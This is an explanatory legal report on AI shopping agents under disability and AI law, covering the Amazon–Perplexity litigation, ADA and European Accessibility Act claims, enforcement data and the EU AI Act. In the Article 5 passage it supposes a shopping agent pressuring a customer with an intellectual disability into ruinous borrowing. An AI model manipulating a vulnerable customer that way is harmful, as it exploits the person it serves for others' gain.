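Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, as Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, said in a brief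 joined by Mozilla and others that the user's password stays on the user's computer.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the central dispute is over Perplexity's decision not to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have shown Amazon that an agent was active and that Amazon could have used to block it. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

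On 9 March 2026 Judge Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before trial) against Perplexity. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, even if customers had let the Assistant into their accounts (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

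The same appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but he reasoned that these acts did not by themselves amount to access. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for using the Assistant. He found Amazon's evidence of a security risk limited, and wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

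The ruling is narrow. Smith stated that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court interpreted only the word "access" in the two computer-misuse laws, on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or could be liable for the Assistant in tort. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through private terms of service.

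On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request for the full court to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so new technical evidence could change the result.

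That weekend Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. The August ruling may not protect Muse. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that courts may treat an agent differently if it contacts a website without going through the user's device, and Muse probably does some of its browsing from Meta's servers, since it keeps working after its user closes the app.

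The Ninth Circuit did not rule on accessibility. The Electronic Frontier Foundation came closest to raising it, warning in one sentence that a ruling for Amazon would let websites forbid screen readers and other accessibility tools. The ACLU made a similar point in a blog post, *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, whose examples included pop-up blockers that protect people with photosensitive epilepsy. But its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) is about journalism and research. Neither group's brief relies on the ADA, and none of the outside groups that SCC Online lists in the case is a disability organisation.

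### The claim under the ADA

Suppose the supermarket bans AI agents in its terms and blocks the one the switch user relies on. It has physical stores, so Title III should cover its website. (In the Ninth Circuit, Amazon would be harder to sue, because most of what it sells online has no link to a physical shop.)

The August ruling helps the disabled customer in one respect. If the user is the one visiting the site and the agent is only his tool, a shop that blocks the agent is turning away a customer. But the same reasoning also exposes him to possible lawsuits. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue users.

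His best argument is that the supermarket must make a reasonable modification to its ban. He could ask for an exception only for his own account, perhaps on condition that the agent identifies itself and he approves each payment.

The ADA regulation's rule on Segways and similar vehicles is a useful comparison. Most people who ride them aren't disabled, and a shop may generally ban them. But it must admit a customer who uses one because of a mobility disability, unless it can show that such vehicles can't be operated safely there. In *Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012), Disney argued that a visitor with muscular dystrophy didn't need a Segway because she could use a wheelchair or scooter. The Ninth Circuit rejected this strict reading of "necessary". It held that Disney had to consider how other guests use the park and take reasonable steps to give her a similar experience, though Disney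 could still try to prove that Segways were unsafe.

If the regulation applied by analogy, the supermarket could not win just by showing that the man is able to order with his switch, when it takes him two hours and other customers 15 minutes. The regulation has no provision on software agents.

The customer has a weaker claim under the duty to communicate effectively, because the business chooses which aid to provide and could offer a telephone line instead of allowing his agent. He could compare his agent to a relay operator, whose calls businesses must accept, though a relay operator only repeats what the caller says and a shopping agent may choose the products.

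### What the business could answer

Security is the most serious objection. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Even if Meta is right, there is still a risk, because an agent that buys things must act within the customer's logged-in account. The blog Educated Guesswork observes that an agent sharing the user's passwords and cookies is "basically the user", and anyone who hijacks a shopping agent can do much of what the customer can.

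Under the ADA regulation, safety requirements must rest on actual risks, so the supermarket would need evidence of the risks posed by this agent or similar ones. It would also need to explain why the conditions the customer offered were not enough. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised recommendations would carry less weight, because a supermarket can sell groceries without recommendations and its basic service would be the same.

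A shop can easily block a disabled customer's agent if it identifies itself, and has a good reason to block it if it hides that it is an agent. The shop could solve this by noting on the customer's account that his agent is allowed, but he would have to disclose that he needs the agent because of a disability.

The exclusion for personal devices doesn't help the supermarket much, because the disabled customer already has an agent and isn't asking the supermarket to supply one. Similarly, a shop that doesn't have to supply wheelchairs still can't turn away a customer who arrives in his own.

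The supermarket could also point out that the customer accepted its terms. But a ban on agents is still a policy when it appears in a contract, and if putting a policy in its terms were enough to protect a business, it could avoid most of its ADA duties. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group that supported Amazon, argued that users can't "pass along" their access to password-protected areas when the site's owner has forbidden it. If the supermarket lets a carer log in and order for him, it would have to explain why software is different, and it might reply that a carer doesn't make thousands of requests an hour.

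Contract terms are a greater threat to developers, who have no obvious right to a disability exception. The data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's anti-hacking claim on appeal, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended in a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. If Amazon won a similar injunction against an agent's developer, disabled customers could lose the agent without having taken part in the case.

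Finally, the supermarket could offer another accessible route, such as a telephone line or its own shopping agent. An agent that worked with his switch would be a strong answer to his claim, because it could save him the same two hours. He might object that the supermarket's agent can't compare prices at other shops, which other customers do by opening a second tab. But the ADA probably doesn't require one shop to help him buy from another.

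The result would depend mainly on these facts:

| Fact | Better for the customer | Better for the business |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering without the agent | Takes hours, or fails at the checkout | Takes about as long as it takes others |
| The other route | Short opening hours, fewer products or higher prices | Same hours, products and prices |
| Identification | The agent identifies itself | The agent poses as an ordinary browser |
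| What the agent can do | Fills the basket and waits for approval | Pays without asking |
| Evidence of risk | None, or the shop admits a partner's agent | Fraud or data loss linked to this agent |
| What he asked for | An exception for himself | Entry for all agents |

A customer whose situation matches most of the facts in the middle column would have a good claim to an exception. A demand that the shop open its site to every agent would probably fail, because most people who benefited would have no disability-related need.

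### Compatibility under the European Accessibility Act

The EAA's definition of assistive technology includes software used to improve or substitute for a disabled person's abilities, so an agent could qualify when someone uses it that way. The Act also requires e-commerce websites to be "robust", which in WCAG means that a wide variety of software, including assistive technology, can interpret their content reliably.

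A customer could argue that a site isn't "robust" under WCAG if it blocks the agent he uses to operate it. The business would reply that robustness concerns how it codes the page, and that its site works with screen readers and switches. The business's reading fits WCAG better, since the tests for robustness cover names, roles and states, not which visitors a site admits. The requirement probably doesn't give the agent a right to access the site, but it may help indirectly, because the labels required for screen readers also help any agent that reads the accessibility tree.

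### Do customers' AI tools excuse an inaccessible website?

The opposite argument, that businesses needn't fix their websites because disabled customers now have AI tools to get around the faults, is equally untested.

The argument has some basis in the ADA, which lets businesses choose how to communicate as long as the method works. If a free tool on every phone could reliably operate an unlabelled form, a blind customer could place the same order as everyone else, and the business could put the money it saved by not fixing the form toward barriers that AI can't remove.

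But the ADA places the duty on the business. This defence would shift the work to the customer, who would have to learn to use a tool, let another company see what is on her screen, and deal with the tool's mistakes. If the agent ticks an unlabelled box as "gift wrap" when the box means "repeat this order every week", she may not find out until the second delivery. Since a business can't require her to bring a person to interpret, it is hard to see why it could require her to bring software.

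In the Domino's case, the nearest precedent, the business owned the telephone line, but an AI agent belongs to another company, which could change it, raise its price or withdraw it at any time.

State and local governments have even less room for this defence once their WCAG deadlines arrive. The 2024 Title II rule allows alternative designs that provide substantially equivalent or greater accessibility, so a city might try to rely on an agent that it provided and tested. But it would struggle to argue that an agent residents must find for themselves is part of its design.

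A business that argued that customers' AI agents make its service accessible would have to keep admitting those agents, because blocking them would remove the only accessible route it had claimed to offer.

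## Who enforces these laws, and does enforcement change software?

In the United States, private plaintiffs do most of the enforcement through individual lawsuits. The European Union assigns enforcement mainly to national authorities, but the first court rulings under the European Accessibility Act (EAA) came from cases that disability associations brought in France. Popular websites have become slightly more accessible since 2019, though the figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to the law.

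### What each enforcer can ask for

A private plaintiff who wins under Title III of the ADA gets a court order and usually her legal fees, but no compensation. If a blind customer can't use a supermarket's ordering agent, she might win access after two years in court but receive no compensation for the time she went without it. State law can also provide compensation. California's Unruh Act treats a violation of the ADA as a violation of state law, with a minimum award of $4,000 for each offence. New York's Civil Rights Law sets an award of $100 to $500, though state and New York City human rights laws also allow compensation.

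Federal judges in California often refuse to hear the state claim alongside the ADA claim, according to Vu and colleagues, so some plaintiffs who want the $4,000 go to state court.

The Justice Department can ask a court for compensation for victims as well as a civil penalty. Congress set the maximum penalty at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, and the Department has since raised both for inflation. It can sue only over a pattern of discrimination or an issue of general public importance. The Department has also become less active, and Vu and colleagues report that many of its civil rights lawyers have left, including some who worked on disability. They don't expect the Democrats' winning both houses of Congress to change this quickly, because the administration decides which cases the Department pursues. But they warn businesses that complaints filed today could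 support investigations under a later administration.

In the EU, each member state appoints authorities to check products and services, follow up complaints and make companies correct faults. Article 29 of the EAA requires member states to let consumers take a company to court or to the responsible authority. Associations with a legitimate interest must be able to act on behalf of a complainant or in support of one. In France, fines go up to €7,500, or €15,000 for a repeat offence, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital accessibility*. Those amounts are small for a large retailer, but they add up across products, services and obligations, and the authorities can impose daily penalties or suspend sales of a product.

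### How many lawsuits there are

Launey and Vu (2026) count federal lawsuits over inaccessible websites each year by searching court news reports for keywords and reading the results. Their total rose 27 percent in 2025, bringing it close to the 2022 peak of 3,255. It excludes state court cases and demand letters that end in a payment before anyone sues. Many New York plaintiffs now file in state court because federal judges in New York have become stricter about standing. UsableNet, an accessibility company, includes state court cases, and its figure, which appears in BeAccessible's *Americans with Disabilities Act Statistics and Trends*, is much higher.

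| Lawsuits counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Federal website suits | 2024 | 2,452 |
| Federal website suits | 2025 | 3,117 |
| Website and app suits in federal and state courts | 2025 | More than 5,000 |
| All federal Title III suits | 2025 | 8,667 |
| All federal Title III suits | January to June 2026 | 5,006 |
| Federal Title III suits by people without lawyers | 2024 | 1,774 |
| Federal Title III suits by people without lawyers | January to September 2025 | 1,867 |

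The half-year figure for 2026 is 9 percent higher than a year earlier, but website suits may not have risen. The figure includes suits about ramps, parking spaces and hotel rooms, as does the annual total of 8,667 from Vu, Launey and Ryan. Nearly half of the 2026 cases were in California, where federal website suits are rare.

Suits by people without lawyers are increasing faster, and their monthly average rose by 40 percent between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. Vu and colleagues attribute much of this to AI tools such as ChatGPT. They describe complaints that cite nonexistent cases, and long briefs that arrive sooner than anyone could have typed them. Their evidence is what they have seen as lawyers who defend businesses, and they don't count how many plaintiffs used AI. The figures again cover every kind of Title III suit. Their explanation is still plausible, because a plaintiff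 who can't recover damages has difficulty paying a lawyer, and AI makes it much easier to sue without one.

### Repeat plaintiffs

A small number of people and law firms bring a large share of the website suits. In Missouri, one plaintiff with one law firm filed all 121 website suits that Vu and colleagues found for 2024 and 2025. Barclay Damon, a law firm, lists five people who have together filed 364 suits, all through Gottlieb & Associates. Gottlieb has filed more than 2,400 in federal court, roughly a tenth of the 22,364 suits in Launey and Vu's annual counts for 2017 to 2025. This share is only an estimate, because the two counts may define a website suit differently.

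A blind person who shops online every week will meet hundreds of inaccessible websites, and the ADA doesn't limit her to suing over one of them, so filing many suits isn't evidence of bad faith. The content of the complaints is better evidence of a problem. In a statement to a California court, the Justice Department described a plaintiff who had filed more than 15 suits in three months alleging the same barriers "word for word". According to Hinckley Allen, the Department added that his lawyers had filed over 500 similar suits and that most had ended in undisclosed settlements.

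When a settlement is secret, outsiders can't check whether the company repaired anything. The rules on legal fees also give lawyers a reason to settle early. In *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't recover fees merely because their lawsuit prompted the defendant to change. If a shop fixes its website before the judge rules, the blind customer who sued gets what she asked for, but her lawyer may get nothing. A quick settlement avoids that risk, and it suits the shop if it costs less than defending the case.

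Several states have responded with laws against abusive suits. Missouri's law, which took effect in August 2026, lets a business sue the plaintiff and the plaintiff's lawyers if they sued mainly to get the business to pay them rather than spend money defending the case. A court presumes that a suit is abusive if the business began substantial repairs in good faith within 90 days of a written notice. The penalty can reach three times the business's legal fees.

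The 90-day period gives a business good reason to make repairs after it receives a complaint letter but no reason to make them earlier, so it could reasonably decide to wait. The effect of these laws is unproven. Kansas passed a similar law in 2023, and Vu and colleagues found no lawsuits that used it.

The main defence of serial plaintiffs is that hardly anyone else enforces Title III against websites. The Justice Department has never had the staff to sue thousands of shops. If Missouri's single plaintiff had not sued, the state would have had no website suits in those two years. That doesn't excuse copied complaints, but a state that discourages serial suits without funding a regulator will probably get less enforcement overall.

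### What settlements make companies do

A detailed settlement can change how a company works. In 2014 the tax preparation company H&R Block signed a five-year consent decree with the Justice Department and the National Federation of the Blind, after the Federation and two blind customers sued. The company agreed to make its website and apps meet WCAG 2.0 at level AA by fixed dates. It also had to appoint an accessibility coordinator, train its staff and hire an outside consultant to evaluate the site every year. It paid $45,000 to the two customers and a civil penalty of $55,000.

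For software that changes constantly, such as an AI agent, the annual evaluations and the coordinator are worth more than the initial repairs.

The clothing retailer Fashion Nova reached a much weaker agreement after Juan Alcazar, who is legally blind, sued over its website. The *Amended Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers legally blind people nationwide who tried to use the site with a screen reader, with a separate class for those in California. According to the Bureau of Internet Accessibility, Fashion Nova would pay $5.15 million, and claimants could receive up to $4,000 per household.

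In February 2026 the Justice Department asked the judge to reject the agreement. It argued in *Alcazar v. Fashion Nova Inc* that the promised repairs merely restated what the ADA already required, so blind customers would gain little while the lawyers would be paid well. Jenkins, Launey and Egan (2026) report that the Department also objected to the settlement's own website, which it said blind people could not fully use.

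The accessibility law site LFLegal blames the high legal fees on Fashion Nova's decision to fight for five years and argues that the company should have spent the money on accessibility. That explains the size of the fees, but it doesn't address the Department's objection to the repairs. A promise to obey the law adds little that a judge can enforce beyond the law itself. The H&R Block decree had dates, a technical standard and an outside evaluator, so anyone could tell whether the company had complied.

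### The order against accessiBe

Many businesses have tried to avoid all this by buying an automated repair tool. One of the best known is accessiBe's accessWidget. A website owner adds a line of code, and the tool tries to correct the page in each visitor's browser, using AI to write image descriptions and label controls. accessiBe told customers that the tool could make any website comply with WCAG and keep it compliant as the content changed.

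In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, accused the company of making these claims without adequate evidence. The tool had left some customers' websites with basic faults. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April 2025. The order bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products make a website comply with WCAG unless it has evidence.

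The FTC relied on the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices rather than on disability law, and the immediate victims were the businesses that had paid for the tool. It could therefore act directly against the developer, which a customer suing under Title III would struggle to do. The FTC could do the same if the developer of an AI agent advertises it as "fully accessible" when people who stutter can't use it.

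But the order doesn't require accessiBe's tool to work. A developer that makes no claims about accessibility has nothing to retract, however badly its agent works for disabled customers. The order also leaves businesses that bought the tool responsible for their own websites.

### The European record since June 2025

France has produced the only court rulings so far. Within days of the EAA's start date, the associations apiDV and Droit Pluriel sent formal notices to the supermarket companies Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, giving them until 1 September 2025 to make their online shops accessible. The associations had asked blind and partially sighted people with technical experience to test the sites (Silktide, 2026). In November 2025, the associations applied for emergency court orders.

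Auchan won the first case on 5 May 2026, although the Lille court found serious accessibility faults on its site in 13 of the 19 areas the associations had tested. The court dismissed the claim because the subsidiary that runs the site had a turnover below the €250 million threshold in France's older accessibility law. *L'accessibilité des sites internet en France, un cadre juridique encore flou* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) points out that the judge could have applied the newer, more specific statute instead, or interpreted French law in line with the directive. That would have been the better reading, since the EAA's only exemption based on size is for microenterprises. The appeal court in Douai will decide the case.

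A court in Caen ruled against Carrefour a month later, on 4 June. It gave the company six months to make its website and app accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay after that. AccessiWay also reports €10,000 in damages, which other accounts of the ruling don't mention.

Carrefour argued unsuccessfully that it already met 71 percent of the criteria in RGAA, the French accessibility standard, and that its site changed every day. The judge held that the site had to be "totally accessible", according to a Droit Pluriel passage quoted in *France's major court decision supporting digital accessibility under the EAA* (Luken, 2026). Lawyers call this an obligation of result, meaning that a company must achieve the outcome, not just make a reasonable effort.

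That reading would make it hard for shops to use AI agents lawfully, because no shop can guarantee that a language model will never produce a badly structured answer. If another court applied the Caen ruling strictly to an agent, a single unreadable table could be a breach.

The penalty is tiny for a company of Carrefour's size. At €500 a day, a full year of delay would cost €182,500, which the group takes in about every minute, based on Silktide's figure of roughly €90 billion in worldwide revenue. The publicity and the risk of a larger penalty later may matter more. Carrefour told the court that it already planned to reach 100 percent by the end of 2026, so the order may not be the reason if it succeeds. Counted from the ruling, the six months ended on 4 December 2026.

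The case against E.Leclerc was due for a hearing on 22 September, according to Silktide, and the one against Picard had no hearing date. Neither case appears to have led to a ruling. Luken notes that a French class action over the tax authority's website, which some accounts group with these cases, relies on the rules for public bodies, not on the EAA.

Regulators have moved more slowly than the associations:

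- **France:** The consumer authority, the DGCCRF, is inspecting online shops and expects its first results in early 2027, as Deboisière (2026), in *Accessibilité numérique*, reports.
- **Sweden:** The regulator PTS increased the number of online shops it was examining from 28 to 39 in March 2026 and plans to inspect apps next, according to Silktide.
- **Netherlands:** The authorities have issued guidance, but Silktide describes public action there as still rare.
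- **Germany:** A market surveillance authority for accessibility has operated since September 2025. Private parties also send warning letters under competition law, which makes Germany a little more like the United States.

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under the EAA. Silktide mentions a Norwegian penalty of 50,000 kroner (about €4,500) a day, but it concerned a public health portal. Health services aren't among the services the EAA covers, so the penalty was probably imposed under other Norwegian rules.

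### Have websites improved?

WebAIM has run an automated checker on the home pages of the top million websites every year since 2019. It found WCAG failures on 97.8 percent of the pages in 2019 and 94.8 percent in 2025, an average improvement of half a percentage point a year.

This measure is harsh because a single fault counts as a failure. The number of faults shows more improvement. The average home page had about 60 detectable errors in 2019 and 51 in 2025, even though the average page grew from 782 elements to 1,257. The share of elements with an error therefore fell from roughly one in 13 to one in 25. But some faults became more common, such as buttons with no text for a screen reader to announce, which appeared on 25 percent of home pages in 2019 and nearly 30 percent in 2025.

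WebAIM's data can't establish whether the lawsuits caused the improvement, and the 94.8 percent figure doesn't mean they failed. The list includes websites from all over the world, many of them beyond the reach of American courts, and it changes from year to year. Better templates could have reduced errors on thousands of sites whose owners had never heard of the ADA. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without the lawsuits. An automated checker misses many faults, and a home page may pass while the checkout remains unusable.

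A more useful study would match each of a few hundred sued shops with a similar shop that nobody had sued. Researchers could test both with screen reader users before the lawsuit and again a year later. If the sued shops improved more, the lawsuits probably helped. The study could also compare secret settlements with public ones that require outside testing.

French experience suggests that a legal duty without enforcement achieves little. In 2018, France extended its older accessibility law to companies with a turnover above €250 million. According to a French monitoring group cited by Silktide, only 3.4 percent of major companies' websites were accessible in 2025. But the United States has had far more lawsuits, and most of its websites still have faults too. One likely reason is that any one business faces little risk of being sued, since the roughly 5,000 suits a year that UsableNet counts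 are few compared with the number of American businesses with websites.

Enforcement could change AI agents more widely than it changes websites. Each shop's website has its own code, so a lawsuit against one shop usually repairs one site, but many shops may use an agent from the same developer. If a lawsuit against one of them led the developer to make its shared voice agent wait longer before responding, callers who stutter would benefit at every shop that used it. The developer could instead change the setting only for the shop that was sued. A plaintiff who wanted the wider repair would need to ask for it in the settlement, and the shop would need a contract that let it demand the change from the developer.

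Plaintiffs would also need to find the faults. The typical website suit relies on missing labels and image descriptions, which software can detect on a public page within seconds. Such a scan can't detect that a voice agent misunderstands slurred speech. Someone with slurred speech has to call the agent, probably several times, and keep a record of what happened. Unless that becomes easier, plaintiffs will probably sue over the buttons in an agent's chat window long before they sue over its speech recognition.

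## What do general AI laws require that accessibility laws do not, and the reverse?

The EU's AI Act will require developers of certain AI systems to assess risks, test the systems before release and report serious incidents. The ADA, Section 508 and the EAA have no equivalent set of safety duties, but they do more to help disabled customers use ordinary agents, such as one that orders groceries. The United States has no general federal AI law, though several states have passed narrower ones.

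### The AI Act's provisions on disability

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few practices, regulates in detail "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and requires disclosure when people deal with an AI system. It places few binding duties on most other AI. Its main duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer.

Published timetables for the Act conflict. For example, the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists 29 May as the date the latest amendments were adopted, but the Council approved them on 29 June. The dates below therefore come from the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

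| Provision | Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | AI must not exploit vulnerabilities due to disability | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 50 | People must learn, in an accessible way, that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 16, for listed uses such as hiring | High-risk systems must meet EU accessibility requirements | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
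| Article 16, for AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 95 | None; encourages voluntary codes that may cover accessibility | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Article 5 is a behavioural requirement that forbids AI from exploiting a person's vulnerability due to disability if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Suppose a shopping agent learns from its conversations that a customer has an intellectual disability, and presses him until he borrows far more than he can repay. That could break the ban even if nobody designed the agent to do it, because Article 5 covers the effect as well as the objective. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

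Most accessibility failures fall outside the ban. An agent that a blind customer can't operate shuts her out, but it doesn't exploit her disability.

### Accessibility duties for high-risk systems

Article 16 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of the EAA and the Web Accessibility Directive. This matters most for software used at work. For example, the EAA probably doesn't cover an agent that interviews job applicants for employers, but the AI Act classifies recruitment as high-risk, so the agent's provider must still meet those requirements.

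A provider could argue that Article 16 leaves the scope of the two directives unchanged, so the provider of an interview agent outside both would have no accessibility duties under it. That reading would give the provision almost no purpose, since companies within the directives' scope must comply anyway. Where the EAA and the AI Act overlap, companies normally don't have to prove accessibility twice. Under the EAA chapter headed *Accessibility requirements in other Union acts*, authorities must normally presume that a product or service that meets the EAA's requirements also satisfies accessibility duties in other EU laws.

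Article 16 might also apply to general-purpose agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the other documents suggested such uses. If the final guidelines keep this rule, the developer of a consumer agent that could also screen job applicants would have to clearly exclude that use or make the agent accessible, and excluding the use would usually be cheaper.

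The postponement also exempts more systems, because a high-risk system on the market before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An interview agent launched in early 2027 could therefore remain inaccessible for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments don't specify whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant change, though a regulator would have good reason to treat it as one.

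The amendments also moved machinery into a separate set of rules. The Commission must write new health and safety requirements for AI in machines, such as a factory robot that takes spoken orders. These requirements must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that does not include Article 16.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 requires developers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers agents as well as chatbots, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The amendments gave older systems extra time only to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and that extension ended on 2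 December.

The notice must come no later than the first interaction and must conform to the "applicable accessibility requirements". If an online shop's agent identifies itself only by a robot icon with no text description, sighted customers can tell that it is an AI, but a blind customer may think she is chatting with a member of staff. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, puts the maximum fine for most companies at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

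It is unclear whether an AI agent's notices must be accessible when no accessibility law covers the agent. TrustArc, a compliance company, summarises the Commission's guidelines as requiring notices that disabled people can access, in accordance with "applicable" EU accessibility requirements. The developer of a stand-alone assistant outside the EAA could argue that none apply. The AI Act's preamble supports the opposite view, because it calls for these notices to be in accessible formats without that limit, but a preamble isn't binding.

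### How well the AI Act suits agents

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act never defines an "agent", but that agents meet its definition of an AI system. (The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of specialisms for the bodies that certify AI systems.) Nannini and colleagues advise developers to begin by listing an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. That conclusion does not cover a shopping agent with the same problem, because shopping isn't a high-risk use.

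Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act poorly suited to agents more generally. Its rules rely on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release and on a person being able to follow its actions and stop it in time. The developer of a high-risk system must design it for human oversight, but the deployer has no clear duty to carry out all the planned oversight. In most cases, companies also classify their own systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent, so some developers won't know whether Article 16 applies to them.

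Gardhouse and colleagues, citing Article 95 and the preamble, say the Act encourages developers to provide access for disabled people but does not require it. This is accurate for most consumer agents but leaves out Article 16. Nannini and colleagues name seven other EU laws that developers of agents must consider, but not the EAA. They also omit it from their list of laws that a customer service agent can trigger, although it clearly covers such an agent at a consumer bank or an online shop. A developer who relied on that list could prepare for the 2027 rules and still violate the EAA, which has applied since June 2025.

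### AI laws in the United States

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

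The last of these provisions comes closest to a rule on agents' conduct. But if an agent sent a user's private email to a stranger, the user might not count as a third party.

State laws are narrower, but some are already in force. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from passing off a bot as a person online to sell something. Utah requires a business to tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. California also requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, but an agent repeatedly misunderstanding disabled customers would not normally count as such an incident.

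State AI laws differ on whether discrimination requires intent. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, including disabled people. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since the same month, requires intent, which a harmful effect alone doesn't prove. A Texas employer whose interview agent unintentionally marks down slow speakers may comply with the state's AI law and still violate Title I of the ADA, which doesn't require intent for tests that screen out disabled applicants.

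Colorado's 2024 AI law was the broadest of any state's when it passed. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions. It also required deployers to give consumers notices in a format accessible to disabled people. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's effective date.

### Would a federal override reach disability law?

A law that overrode only state AI laws would not affect the ADA, because the ADA is federal. To weaken the ADA, Congress would have to amend it or pass a conflicting law. Transformer reports that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

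State disability laws are more exposed to a federal ban on state AI regulation, and whether they survived would depend on the ban's wording. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1. The House text exempted requirements in generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems. California's Unruh Act would probably have survived under that exemption, since a business must serve disabled customers equally whether it uses a chatbot or an ordinary order form. Rules written specifically for AI, such as the one in Illinois, would have been at much greater risk.

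Under a broader ban without that exception, a blind customer in California could still get a court order under the ADA against a shop with an inaccessible agent, but the shop would argue that she had lost her $4,000 claim under state law.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a statute, so state disability laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would not interfere with how states buy and use AI. If Congress passed it, accessibility conditions in state contracts, like those in Massachusetts, would be more likely to survive than similar rules for private companies.

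### The four laws compared

| | ADA | Section 508 | EAA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Employers, state and local governments, businesses open to the public | Federal agencies | Companies that supply listed products and services | Mainly developers; deployers have fewer duties |
| What triggers the duty | Employing or serving people | Developing, buying, maintaining or using technology | Offering a listed product or service to EU consumers | A banned practice, a high-risk use or direct contact with people |
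| Does it reach behaviour? | Yes, if the behaviour disadvantages disabled people | Slightly | In places, such as response times and plain language | Yes for banned and high-risk uses; otherwise mainly disclosure |
| Who can enforce it | Individuals and federal agencies | Individuals, against the agency | National authorities, consumers and associations | National authorities and the EU's AI Office; individuals can complain |
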